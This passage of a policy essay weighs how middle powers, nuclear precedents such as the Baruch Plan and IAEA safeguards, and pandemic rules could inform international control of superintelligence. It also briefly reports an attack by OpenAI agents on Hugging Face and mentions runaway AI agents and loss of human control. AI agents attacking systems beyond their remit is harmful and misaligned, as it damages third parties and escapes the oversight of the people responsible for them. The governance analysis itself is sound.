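Even if supplies were cut off completely, existing chips would keep running. Suppose that each year the world's stock of AI chips doubles and algorithms become three times as efficient. Developers would then have six times as much effective computing power after one year and 36 times as much after two. Without new chips, they would have three times as much after one year and nine times as much after two. Withholding supplies would therefore slow AI down considerably, but it would do little to stop a company that was a year away from superintelligence.

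Japan has tried something like this on a smaller scale. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened controls on three chip materials that South Korea needed. South Korean factories kept running, partly because Japan went on granting licences. The South Korean government paid to develop other suppliers, shoppers boycotted Japanese goods, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. Restricting exports gives customers a reason to find other suppliers, so a country probably gains more from threatening to do it than from doing it.

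China could retaliate by restricting mineral exports. It dominates the market for rare earths, and Japan and Germany agreed in October to look for other supplies together, according to Japan Today's *Japan, Germany leaders target closer ties on critical minerals*. ASML and Tokyo Electron would also lose one of their largest markets, since each made more than a third of its 2024 sales in China.

American retaliation would be worse. ASML makes its light sources in San Diego, so Washington could stop the company from building new machines. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply around 70% of Europe's cloud computing, and both Europe and Japan buy most of their AI chips from Nvidia. Above all, American forces protect Japan and much of Europe, so a Japanese prime minister who is worried about China will be reluctant to antagonize the United States.

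The middle powers also could not simply build their own frontier AI. Five American technology companies expected to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* concludes that no coalition of middle powers could come close to matching that.

Europe and Japan have so far used their position to work with Washington. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative launched in 2025, aims to secure supplies of chips and raw materials for AI. Even Norway, whose prime minister has led the campaign for international controls, has joined (Norwegian government, *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*). In November, Japan, Britain and the United States were among the countries that moved to strengthen the AI supply chain (*Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security*, 2026).

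Forethought suggests a harder bargain, in which middle powers would help the United States compete with China in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI. If Washington refused, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. The threat might get them access, but carrying it out would give China more computing power and make the race closer. Middle powers cannot easily use the same leverage to get both a share in superintelligence and a delay in building it, and most governments will be tempted to ask for the share.

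### Starting without Washington or Beijing

The September appeal for international oversight asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when AI crosses a capability threshold. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists among the signatories Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and the leaders of eight EU countries, including Germany and the Netherlands. The Dutch signature matters because the Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the lithography machines needed to produce advanced chips. Britain, France and Japan are not on the list.

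The appeal uses the cautious word "explore", and its signatories promised no money, staff or licensing decision, but it goes beyond anything Washington has accepted. The idea grew out of conversations between the leaders of Norway, Finland, Canada and France, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits.

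European officials have also become blunter about the danger. In August, Virkkunen told Finnish television that losing human control was the most serious security threat from AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *AB, yapay zekanın insan kontrolünden çıkmasını ciddi güvenlik riski görüyor*. She did not say that Europe should stop developing AI.

Japan is more reluctant to bind itself. At a meeting in France in November, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for closer cooperation on AI safety but did not sign the final document (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*). Two weeks later, *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) reported that Japan would declare its aim to rank third in AI, behind the United States and China. A government with that ambition may want shared tests and warnings much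 more than a limit on training. In October, Japan agreed to hold a high-level AI dialogue with Germany, which might be an easier first step toward cooperation than a treaty.

Proposals for what a coalition should do vary widely. *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) argues that AI governance should be at the centre of a charter between Canada and the EU to defend their independence in technology. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led alliance at the G7 summit in June. The summit produced nothing binding.

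Some opponents of superintelligence want the middle powers to prevent it themselves. Under their draft agreement, members would stop selling AI hardware to outsiders and stop buying AI services from them. If a country kept working towards superintelligence, the penalties would rise to a full embargo, and members could ultimately claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once members accounted for 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population.

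The EU, the UK and Japan would meet the first condition, with roughly a quarter of world GDP. But they have only about 8% of the world's people, so they would need to add countries with about a billion more. India alone would be enough. Without India, the coalition would have to win over several other large developing countries.

MIRI argues that a halt could work without every country if the members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Europe and Japan cannot meet this condition alone. They would need Taiwan and South Korea for the factories, and the United States for most of the cloud computing and the chip designs. Taiwan depends on American protection even more than Japan does, so it is the member least likely to defy the United States.

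### Could a coalition reduce the risk by itself?

A coalition could reduce some risks without the United States or China. Its members could screen orders for synthetic DNA, warn one another about runaway AI agents and keep untested models out of their markets. They could also fund research on verification and build the neutral data centre that the United States and China would need because they distrust each other. Officials in Japan and the EU already have experience of being inspected, since nuclear inspectors have worked there for decades.

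Europe and Japan alone could not stop an American or Chinese company from building superintelligence for its own use. Trade pressure might delay the project, but cutting off supplies late could look like an attack and might persuade a government to finish the work before it ran short of chips. Europe and Japan could therefore greatly reduce existential risk only by persuading the United States and China to cooperate.

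The best way to do that is probably to make the United States and China the same conditional offer. The coalition would keep supplying any country that accepted inspections and common limits, and would gradually restrict supplies to one that refused. This would give Beijing a reason to show restraint, which current export controls do not, and give each superpower some assurance that the other would face restrictions if it cheated. Washington would strongly object to easing controls on China, and the Netherlands and Japan could hardly go ahead without its consent.

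Going first would also be expensive for a few countries. If ASML lost its American parts or its Chinese customers, Dutch workers and shareholders would bear most of the loss, while everyone would share the benefit of a safer world. The United States could offer the Netherlands or Japan a private deal to leave the coalition. To hold together, the coalition would need to agree in advance on how to compensate members that faced retaliation, but the September appeal does not mention compensation.

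## What nuclear governance shows

Most plans for an international AI body borrow from nuclear governance, which offers eighty years of evidence about what rivals will accept from one another. The great powers rejected international ownership of dangerous nuclear plants, banned the nuclear tests they could detect from a distance, and sent inspectors into nearly every country without nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia also limited their arsenals for half a century, until the last limits lapsed in February 2026.

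### An international owner for the atom

In early 1946 a group led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote a plan for the US State Department. It became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after the two officials in charge. The group assumed that inspections alone could not stop countries from building bombs. It proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and bomb-grade material, and do all the dangerous work itself. Countries could run power plants on fuel from the Authority that had been treated to make it useless for weapons, which scientists wrongly believed was possible.

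The Authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no single country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed. But the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end, and the report set no date for it to stop making them.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version at the UN in June 1946. His plan would have left most mining and refining to private companies, imposed "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" on violators, and removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters. The first step would have been a survey of Soviet uranium. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered with a plan under which all countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months, each would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while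 the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, according to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a post on LessWrong.

The veto that Baruch concentrated on probably mattered less than he thought. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond however they chose, even by declaring war. The same is largely true of AI. If the United States or China secretly trained a forbidden model, the other would decide for itself what to do, whatever the voting rules were. A veto over inspections would be more harmful than one over punishment.

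The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed more seriously about who should act first. Wallace said Moscow's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking Moscow to reveal both before the United States gave up anything. Gromyko wanted the United States to disarm first and trust that nobody else was building a bomb. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if China had to reveal its data centres before Washington slowed its own companies or relaxed its chip controls. Both sides would have to make roughly equal concessions at each stage.

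Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure American officials would also have shown them where to bomb the Soviet Union, and several American generals favoured attacking it before it had a bomb of its own. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and would not accept foreign inspectors. American officials wanted the bomb to defend Europe and were confident of keeping their lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both the skill and the high-grade uranium to catch up soon.

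Better diplomacy would therefore probably not have been enough. Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required very different circumstances, such as two equally strong countries or leaders much more afraid of an arms race. They also warn that this is a single case and that they know far more about American decisions than Soviet ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers tend to treat the episode as a warning. It is encouraging in one respect, because ten months after Hiroshima the only country with the bomb officially offered to give it up. A frightened government can adopt a proposal that would have looked absurd a year earlier, though in this case much of the support was shallow and soon disappeared.

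### A test ban that needed no inspectors

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in October 1958. By then, fallout from tests in the atmosphere was alarming people around the world. Aircraft and ground stations could detect those tests from far away. Underground tests were harder to identify because instruments could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites.

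By early 1963 the dispute was over how many inspections to allow each year. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, believed an American negotiator had already told the Soviets that about three would be enough, and he felt cheated when the United States asked for more. Neither government would move further. That July, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain left underground tests out of the treaty and agreed on the rest in less than two weeks.

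The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not end the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. France and China, which were still developing their weapons, refused to sign. A treaty to ban every test followed in 1996 but has still not taken effect.

The closest equivalent to the test ban for AI would limit only what a rival can see without permission, such as the construction of enormous data centres. Governments could agree on such a limit much faster than on access to laboratories. But the test ban moved tests underground, and a limit on construction could push developers towards smaller sites and better algorithms, which are harder to detect.

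### How safeguards work

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, and partly because the United States protected allies that might otherwise have built their own. The treaty recognises five countries as weapon states because they had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promised to negotiate on disarmament. The other members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections, and received a right to civilian nuclear technology.

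The IAEA, founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. Its safeguards have five steps:

1. Declaration. A state tells the agency what nuclear material it has and where, and explains the design of each plant.
2. Accounting. The plant's operator records everything that enters and leaves, and regularly measures what is there.
3. Inspection. Inspectors compare the records with the material, take samples, and install cameras and seals that show whether anyone has moved it.
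4. Report. The agency's director general reports problems to a board of 35 states, which can find by majority vote that a state has broken its obligations.
5. Referral. The board reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them.

The second step is simple arithmetic:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

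If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 280 kg and ends with 515 kg, then 5 kg is missing. That could be theft or imprecise measurement. To decide how much to worry, the agency uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb. It also sets a goal for how quickly inspectors should detect the loss of that much material, with shorter times for material that a state could turn into a weapon faster.

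| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

(Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. In highly enriched uranium it makes up at least 20%.)

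Accounting works less well in very large plants. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% measurement error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors also have to rely on cameras, seals and their own presence.

Chips would be easier to account for than nuclear material, because inspectors can count them exactly. But no one can move a sealed fuel rod without breaking the seal, whereas someone could use a chip to train a forbidden model without moving the chip or breaking its seal.

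Cost is probably not the main obstacle. The IAEA's regular budget for safeguards is somewhat over €150 million a year, less than Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in two days during the third quarter of 2026.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that they had not been visiting. In practice, the inspectors had checked only the material that Iraq had declared.

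Governments answered with the Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must also report related research, equipment factories and uranium mines, and must let inspectors visit undeclared places, often with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can take swabs, because plants that handle uranium leave microscopic particles that are very hard to remove. The protocol is voluntary, though more than 140 states have brought it into force. An AI body should have these powers from the start, because the governments that most need watching may be the least willing to add them later.

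North Korea is a different kind of failure, because inspectors found the problem early. In 1992 it declared about 90 grams of separated plutonium, but chemical samples suggested it had made more. It refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites, and in 1993 it announced it would leave the NPT. A deal with the United States froze its programme the next year. When the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it left the treaty with the reactor and plutonium it had acquired as a member. It tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after the samples raised suspicion.

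The NPT requires only three months' notice for withdrawal and lets the departing state keep its nuclear plants. North Korea's exit helps explain why MIRI's draft AI treaty would make a departing state give up its large chip clusters first. North Korea's exit also shows that detecting a violation may not be enough to stop it. China feared a collapse on its border, the United States and South Korea feared a war, and neither sanctions nor aid changed North Korea's mind.

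Iran shows how war can disrupt inspections. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in "non-compliance", according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined in.

By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many sites that the attacks had not damaged (IAEA, 2025). Renewed fighting stopped all their work on the ground in February 2026. It resumed in early June with one routine inspection at the Bushehr power plant (IAEA, 2026). Bushehr was still the only place they had visited in the quarter before the IAEA's board met in November (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The agency did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment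 plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The inspectors have also lost track of 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. That contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the loss of a single significant quantity within a month, but by November it had been unable to check this stock for 17 months.

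Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports Iran's position that the attacks caused the breakdown and that it is refusing access in response to aggression. The agency replies that a state can't suspend its safeguards agreement and that no technical reason keeps inspectors away. Both sides have a point. Iran had failed for years to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, but before June 2025 inspectors knew how much highly enriched uranium it had declared. The bombing wrecked Iran's known enrichment plants but also caused inspectors to lose track of that uranium. A state that bombed a suspected AI data centre might likewise destroy the chips but lose track of the models and the people.

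The political response was slow too. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, 15 months after finding a breach. It was the first such report in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) said the agency's statute required the report.

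Older UN sanctions had already returned in September 2025, through a "snapback" clause that governments wrote into the 2015 nuclear deal. The clause restored sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not veto their return. This shows that negotiators can design a penalty that a veto cannot block. But Russia and China rejected the return of sanctions, and Iran still did not admit the inspectors.

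### Who accepts inspectors

The United States, China, Europe and Japan have very different obligations under the NPT. The treaty recognises the United States, China, France and Britain as weapon states, and they let the IAEA inspect only the civilian sites they choose to offer. Japan and most of Europe accept full inspection, including the Additional Protocol. Japan does so even though it has about nine tonnes of separated plutonium on its territory, enough for more than a thousand bombs.

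EU members also belong to Euratom, a European nuclear community that began work in 1958. Its inspectors, who work for the European Commission, check civilian nuclear material in every member state, including France. Euratom legally owns the special fissile material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, although power companies can use it almost as if they owned it. Of the arrangements that survive, this is the closest to the 1946 plan for an international owner. But Euratom's founders were allies who did not want to fight one another again, and military material is exempt. Britain left Euratom when it left the EU in 2020 and now runs its own system under IAEA inspection.

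An AI treaty with the NPT's exemptions would not restrict the United States or China. The American promise of protection let Japan and Germany forgo nuclear weapons, and the treaty would need to offer something similar to countries that gave up frontier AI, perhaps guaranteed access to the best models or a promise of help if someone attacked them with those models.

Resentment over the unequal bargain keeps growing. NPT members meet every five years to review the treaty, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The immediate dispute was over a line stating that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted that the document fault Iran, while Iran wanted it to condemn the attacks on its sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

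Negotiators had already cut much of the draft's content. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists deleted passages on the urgency of disarmament and a successor to New START. Negotiators also removed an early reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, a principle Biden and Xi had accepted in 2024. At the close, Japan supported an American proposal to save one part of the text, and China opposed it. The treaty remains in force, and the next review is in 2031. An AI body that needed unanimity among 191 states would be poorly suited to updating compute thresholds.

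### Limits between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union, the two largest nuclear powers, could not rely on other countries' inspectors, so they monitored each other's weapons. Their first agreements, in 1972, covered missiles and missile defences that satellites could count. By then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah. Both groups checked what left the factories for 13 years without learning how to build the missiles inside. This is an encouraging precedent for monitoring chip factories, but the treaty depended on a Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted a different relationship with the West. Together with the end of the Cold War, arms control agreements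 helped to reduce the world's warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to around 12,000 today.

New START, the last of these treaties, took effect in February 2011. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Washington called this a violation but never accused Russia of exceeding the limits, according to ABC News' *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. Satellites and habit were enough to maintain the limits for several years without inspections. Relying on them would be dangerous for AI, because governments can't photograph a training run the way they can a missile silo.

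New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Russia had offered to respect the treaty's limits for another year, and that Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied. Washington wants a new treaty that includes China and covers Russia's short-range weapons. China said it would not join disarmament talks "at this stage", because the United States and Russia had to cut their much larger arsenals first. Russia said it would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did.

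Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump and Xi also discussed AI that day. The three leaders' statement contained no arms limits or steps towards them, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The same group's editorial, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), points out that their countries already belonged to a five-country nuclear dialogue that had produced no tangible results since 2010. Xi's published remarks omitted the usual demand that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals first, but it is unclear whether the omission is significant.

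China resists nuclear limits that would keep it weaker, much as the Soviet Union did before 1972. This is one more reason to offer China a common ceiling on AI instead of a freeze. China also let an earlier round of nuclear talks lapse after November 2023 because it was angry about American arms sales to Taiwan, and the AI dialogue could end just as easily.

### How long agreements took

| Agreement | What came before it | Time from first formal talks to signature |
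|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Cuban missile crisis | About six months |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Fallout, then the Cuban missile crisis | Almost five years |
| NPT, 1968 | China's first test, in 1964 | About three years |
| First US–Soviet limits, 1972 | No single crisis; a costly race in missiles and missile defences | Two and a half years |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | New missiles in Europe and a war scare in 1983 | Six years |
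| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 | About four years |
| New START, 2010 | No crisis; the previous treaty was expiring | One year |

The Baruch Plan also followed a shock, the destruction of two cities, but talks on it deadlocked in six months. A crisis can get governments to negotiate without getting them to agree. The Cuban crisis was unusually useful because it terrified both leaders and left both countries intact. AI might not provide a warning like that. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July persuaded some company chiefs to ask for a slowdown, but it didn't persuade Trump or Xi.

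The two fastest agreements had special advantages. The hotline limited nobody's weapons, and the negotiators of New START could adapt inspection procedures that both militaries had used since the 1990s. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have no such procedures to adapt, so the four powers' first inspection treaty would probably take years. Under the shortest forecasts, superhuman AI researchers would arrive sooner than that.

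### How far AI resembles uranium

Nuclear safeguards depend on the physical properties of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) observes that nuclear energy involves well-defined techniques and specific materials that are unevenly distributed around the world. Only some parts of AI share these features.

| | Fissile material | AI chips | Trained models | Research |
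|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Few states can enrich uranium or separate plutonium | Few firms can make the best chips, but millions are in use | Anyone with a copy can make another | Ideas spread with the people who have them |
| Visibility | Gives off radiation and leaves particles | Large data centres are visible; their work is not | Invisible outside the computers that hold them | Mostly invisible |
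| Civilian value | About a tenth of the world's electricity | Supports most of the AI industry | The product that customers pay for | The source of better products |
| Ownership | Mostly states at first, now also power companies | Mostly companies | Companies, or anyone if the weights are public | Companies and universities |

Chips are the closest match to nuclear material, so registers, seals, factory monitors and surprise visits could work for them too. The experience with Iraq also applies, since a state that hides chips will leave them out of its declaration. Models and research are a much worse match. The theft of 25 kg of uranium-235 leaves a shortage in someone's accounts, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so there is no shortage to detect.

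A compute threshold would also start going out of date as soon as governments signed it, unlike the IAEA's "significant quantities" for nuclear material. The IAEA has used the same quantities for decades because a bomb needs about as much plutonium today as in the 1970s.

Private ownership does not have to prevent inspection. IAEA inspectors already work in power plants that belong to companies, because governments make inspection a condition of the licence. Private ownership is a much bigger obstacle to a body like the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946. That Authority would have taken over an industry with almost no civilian customers, whereas AI companies already have customers and investors all over the world.

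Zaidi and Dafoe also note that nuclear weapons stop adding much security once a country has enough to retaliate after any attack, whereas they see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. This difference may matter most between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on equal numbers of warheads because a few hundred more would not have let either of them win. Rivals in AI could still agree on a ceiling on capability, but each would keep wondering what the other could do just above it.

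## What pandemic governance shows

Warning each other about epidemics ought to be much easier for governments than limiting nuclear weapons, because they want the weapons and hardly any of them wants an epidemic. Countries have had rules for giving such warnings for decades, and Covid-19 tested those rules severely. Governments have since amended them and adopted a new treaty, which is still not open for signature. The United States has left the World Health Organization, which is responsible for both the rules and the treaty.

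### From a local clinic to a global alarm

That organisation is the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. Its International Health Regulations bind nearly every country. Governments wrote the current version in 2005, two years after the SARS epidemic, and amended it in 2024. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the full text. A warning should pass through five stages:

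1. Detection. Local health workers report unusual illness or deaths, and national officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report.
2. Notification. The officials ask four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad? Is there a significant risk of limits on travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours.
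3. Confirmation. WHO can also follow up press reports and other unofficial sources. A state must answer its questions within 24 hours.
4. Declaration. WHO's director-general consults the state and a committee of experts, then decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern". The state can argue its case but has no veto.
5. Recommendations. WHO advises governments on what to do. The advice expires after three months unless WHO renews it, and no government has to follow it.

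WHO can't enter a country without permission, punish a government for hiding an outbreak or order a lockdown. If a state refuses WHO's help and the danger is great enough, WHO should tell other governments what it knows. The 2024 amendments added a committee to improve compliance, but the committee must be "non-punitive". Governments may also go further than WHO advises. If they do so by turning away travellers or goods, or delaying them for more than a day, they must give WHO their reasons within 48 hours, and WHO can then ask them to reconsider.

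Negotiators of an AI agreement could copy the way governments amend the International Health Regulations. An amendment takes effect after 12 months for every state that has not rejected it within the first ten, so one objector can't delay it for the rest. Negotiators could use the same method to lower a compute threshold every year. But if the United States rejected a change, the new threshold would not cover most of the models that matter.

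### The first weeks of Covid-19

In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan, China, began seeing patients with an unexplained pneumonia. At the request of WHO's member states, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia led an independent review of what happened next. The dates below come from the review's main report, *COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response.

| Date | Event | Days since the first sample |
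|---|---|---|
| 24 December | Doctors send a patient's sample to a private laboratory | 0 |
| 31 December | WHO learns of the outbreak | 7 |
| 3 January | China gives WHO details of 44 cases | 10 |
| 11 January | A complete genome of the virus becomes public | 18 |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm that people are infecting one another | 27 |
| 30 January | WHO declares an emergency | 37 |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic | 78 |

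WHO heard about the COVID-19 outbreak from public sources before it received formal notice from Beijing. Its monitoring system picked up a translated Chinese news story, its China office saw a bulletin from Wuhan's health authority, and Taiwan's disease control agency emailed to ask about the reports. Taiwan is not a member of WHO, because China objects. An AI body that also excluded Taiwan would lose contact with the government that knows most about where advanced chips are made.

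The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome by 2 January, nine days before anyone published it. Meanwhile, China's health commission told laboratories not to release findings about the virus without permission. WHO was also slow. Its expert committee met on 22 and 23 January, split over whether to recommend declaring an emergency, and waited a week to meet again. The Panel thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, and that WHO should have told countries to assume the virus was spreading between people until evidence showed otherwise.

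The longest delay came after WHO declared the emergency. At that point it knew of only 98 cases outside China, in 18 countries. Most governments did little for weeks, and the Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". If cases double every six days, a delay of eight days multiplies the number of cases by about 2.5, and a delay of 41 days by more than 100. The Panel found that many governments didn't know how to respond, and that waiting seemed to have fewer downsides than acting on an uncertain threat.

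A faster warning would therefore have helped much less than it should have. The same could happen with the US–China incident channel unless the two governments agree in advance on a first response, such as disconnecting an affected data centre from the internet.

The Panel wanted WHO to have the power to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. Governments gave WHO neither power in the 2024 amendments, although WHO estimates that the pandemic caused almost 15 million excess deaths in its first two years. The Panel believes its full set of reforms would have stopped the pandemic. That seems optimistic, given how many governments ignored a warning they did receive.

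### What is still in dispute

Doctors first detected the outbreak in Wuhan, and some Chinese laboratories had the genome days before the public did. It is less clear whether China broke the Regulations. By 31 December the outbreak looked serious and unexpected, which should have been enough to require a notification. China says it reported promptly, and it did provide case details on the day WHO formally asked it to confirm the reports.

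The virus's origin remains disputed. It may have passed to people from animals, perhaps at Wuhan's Huanan market, or escaped during research. Suspicion of a leak falls mainly on the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied related viruses. The Panel noted that only 55 to 66% of early confirmed cases had links to the market, so the market might have spread the virus without being its source. Later studies found that even early patients with no known link to the market tended to live near it, which strengthened the case for an animal origin.

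In June 2025 a group of WHO experts concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin for Covid-19 but did not rule out a laboratory accident. China had not given them genetic sequences from many early patients or details of safety at Wuhan's laboratories. The CIA leans towards a laboratory origin, with low confidence, while the White House presents it as fact.

In July 2021, China had already rejected a WHO plan that included audits of those laboratories. Investigators of an AI accident would face a similar problem if a company deleted its logs or the model, and digital records are easier to destroy than laboratory samples. Companies would have to be required to preserve the evidence before anyone knew who was at fault.

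### A treaty that trades samples for vaccines

Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, proposed a pandemic treaty in November 2020. The Panel backed the idea the following May and thought governments could adopt one within six months. WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025) records that member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025, four years after the Panel backed the idea. In committee the day before, 124 states had voted for it and none against. Eleven abstained, including Russia, Iran, Italy and Poland, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2025).

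The agreement requires members to plan for preventing and detecting outbreaks, strengthen their health systems and cooperate on research. Many of these duties apply only "as appropriate" or as far as a country's resources allow. The text published by WHO (2025) says that nothing in it lets the organisation order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans. As with the Regulations, the body that reviews compliance must be non-punitive. After two years in the agreement, a member can leave with a year's notice.

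The most important part of pandemic governance is a bargain in which countries share disease samples in return for access to vaccines. Vaccine makers need samples and genetic sequences from wherever a disease appears, but the countries that supply them have often been the last to get the vaccine. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with WHO for this reason. By spring 2021 rich countries had secured enough Covid-19 vaccine to cover their populations twice over, while fewer than 1% of people in the poorest countries had received a dose.

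Under the agreement, countries would share dangerous pathogens quickly. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as it produced them. It would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices. Companies would take on this duty in contracts with WHO, so it would not depend on their governments.

Negotiators left the details for an annex due by May 2026. They missed that deadline, and the assembly gave them until May 2027, or an earlier special session, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026).

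The main dispute is over how firmly to link access to genetic data with the sharing of vaccines. Scientists can often download genetic sequences from open databases without signing anything. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *PABS negotiations extended; legal certainty stressed by developing countries*, report that developing countries want users to sign binding contracts when they get access. Such contracts would make it harder to take the data without sharing vaccines, but they could also slow research in an emergency.

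In September negotiators were still discussing which laboratories and databases should take part, and even what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on both access and benefits in the latest round, in November (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Governments repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

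No state has ratified the agreement, because none can sign it until the assembly adopts the annex. It will then need 60 ratifications, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Even if negotiators meet their new deadline, signing will begin about six and a half years after Michel's proposal. That pace is discouraging for anyone who wants an AI treaty before 2028, especially because the pandemic treaty limits no country's military power and followed a disaster that every government had lived through.

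### Where the four powers stand

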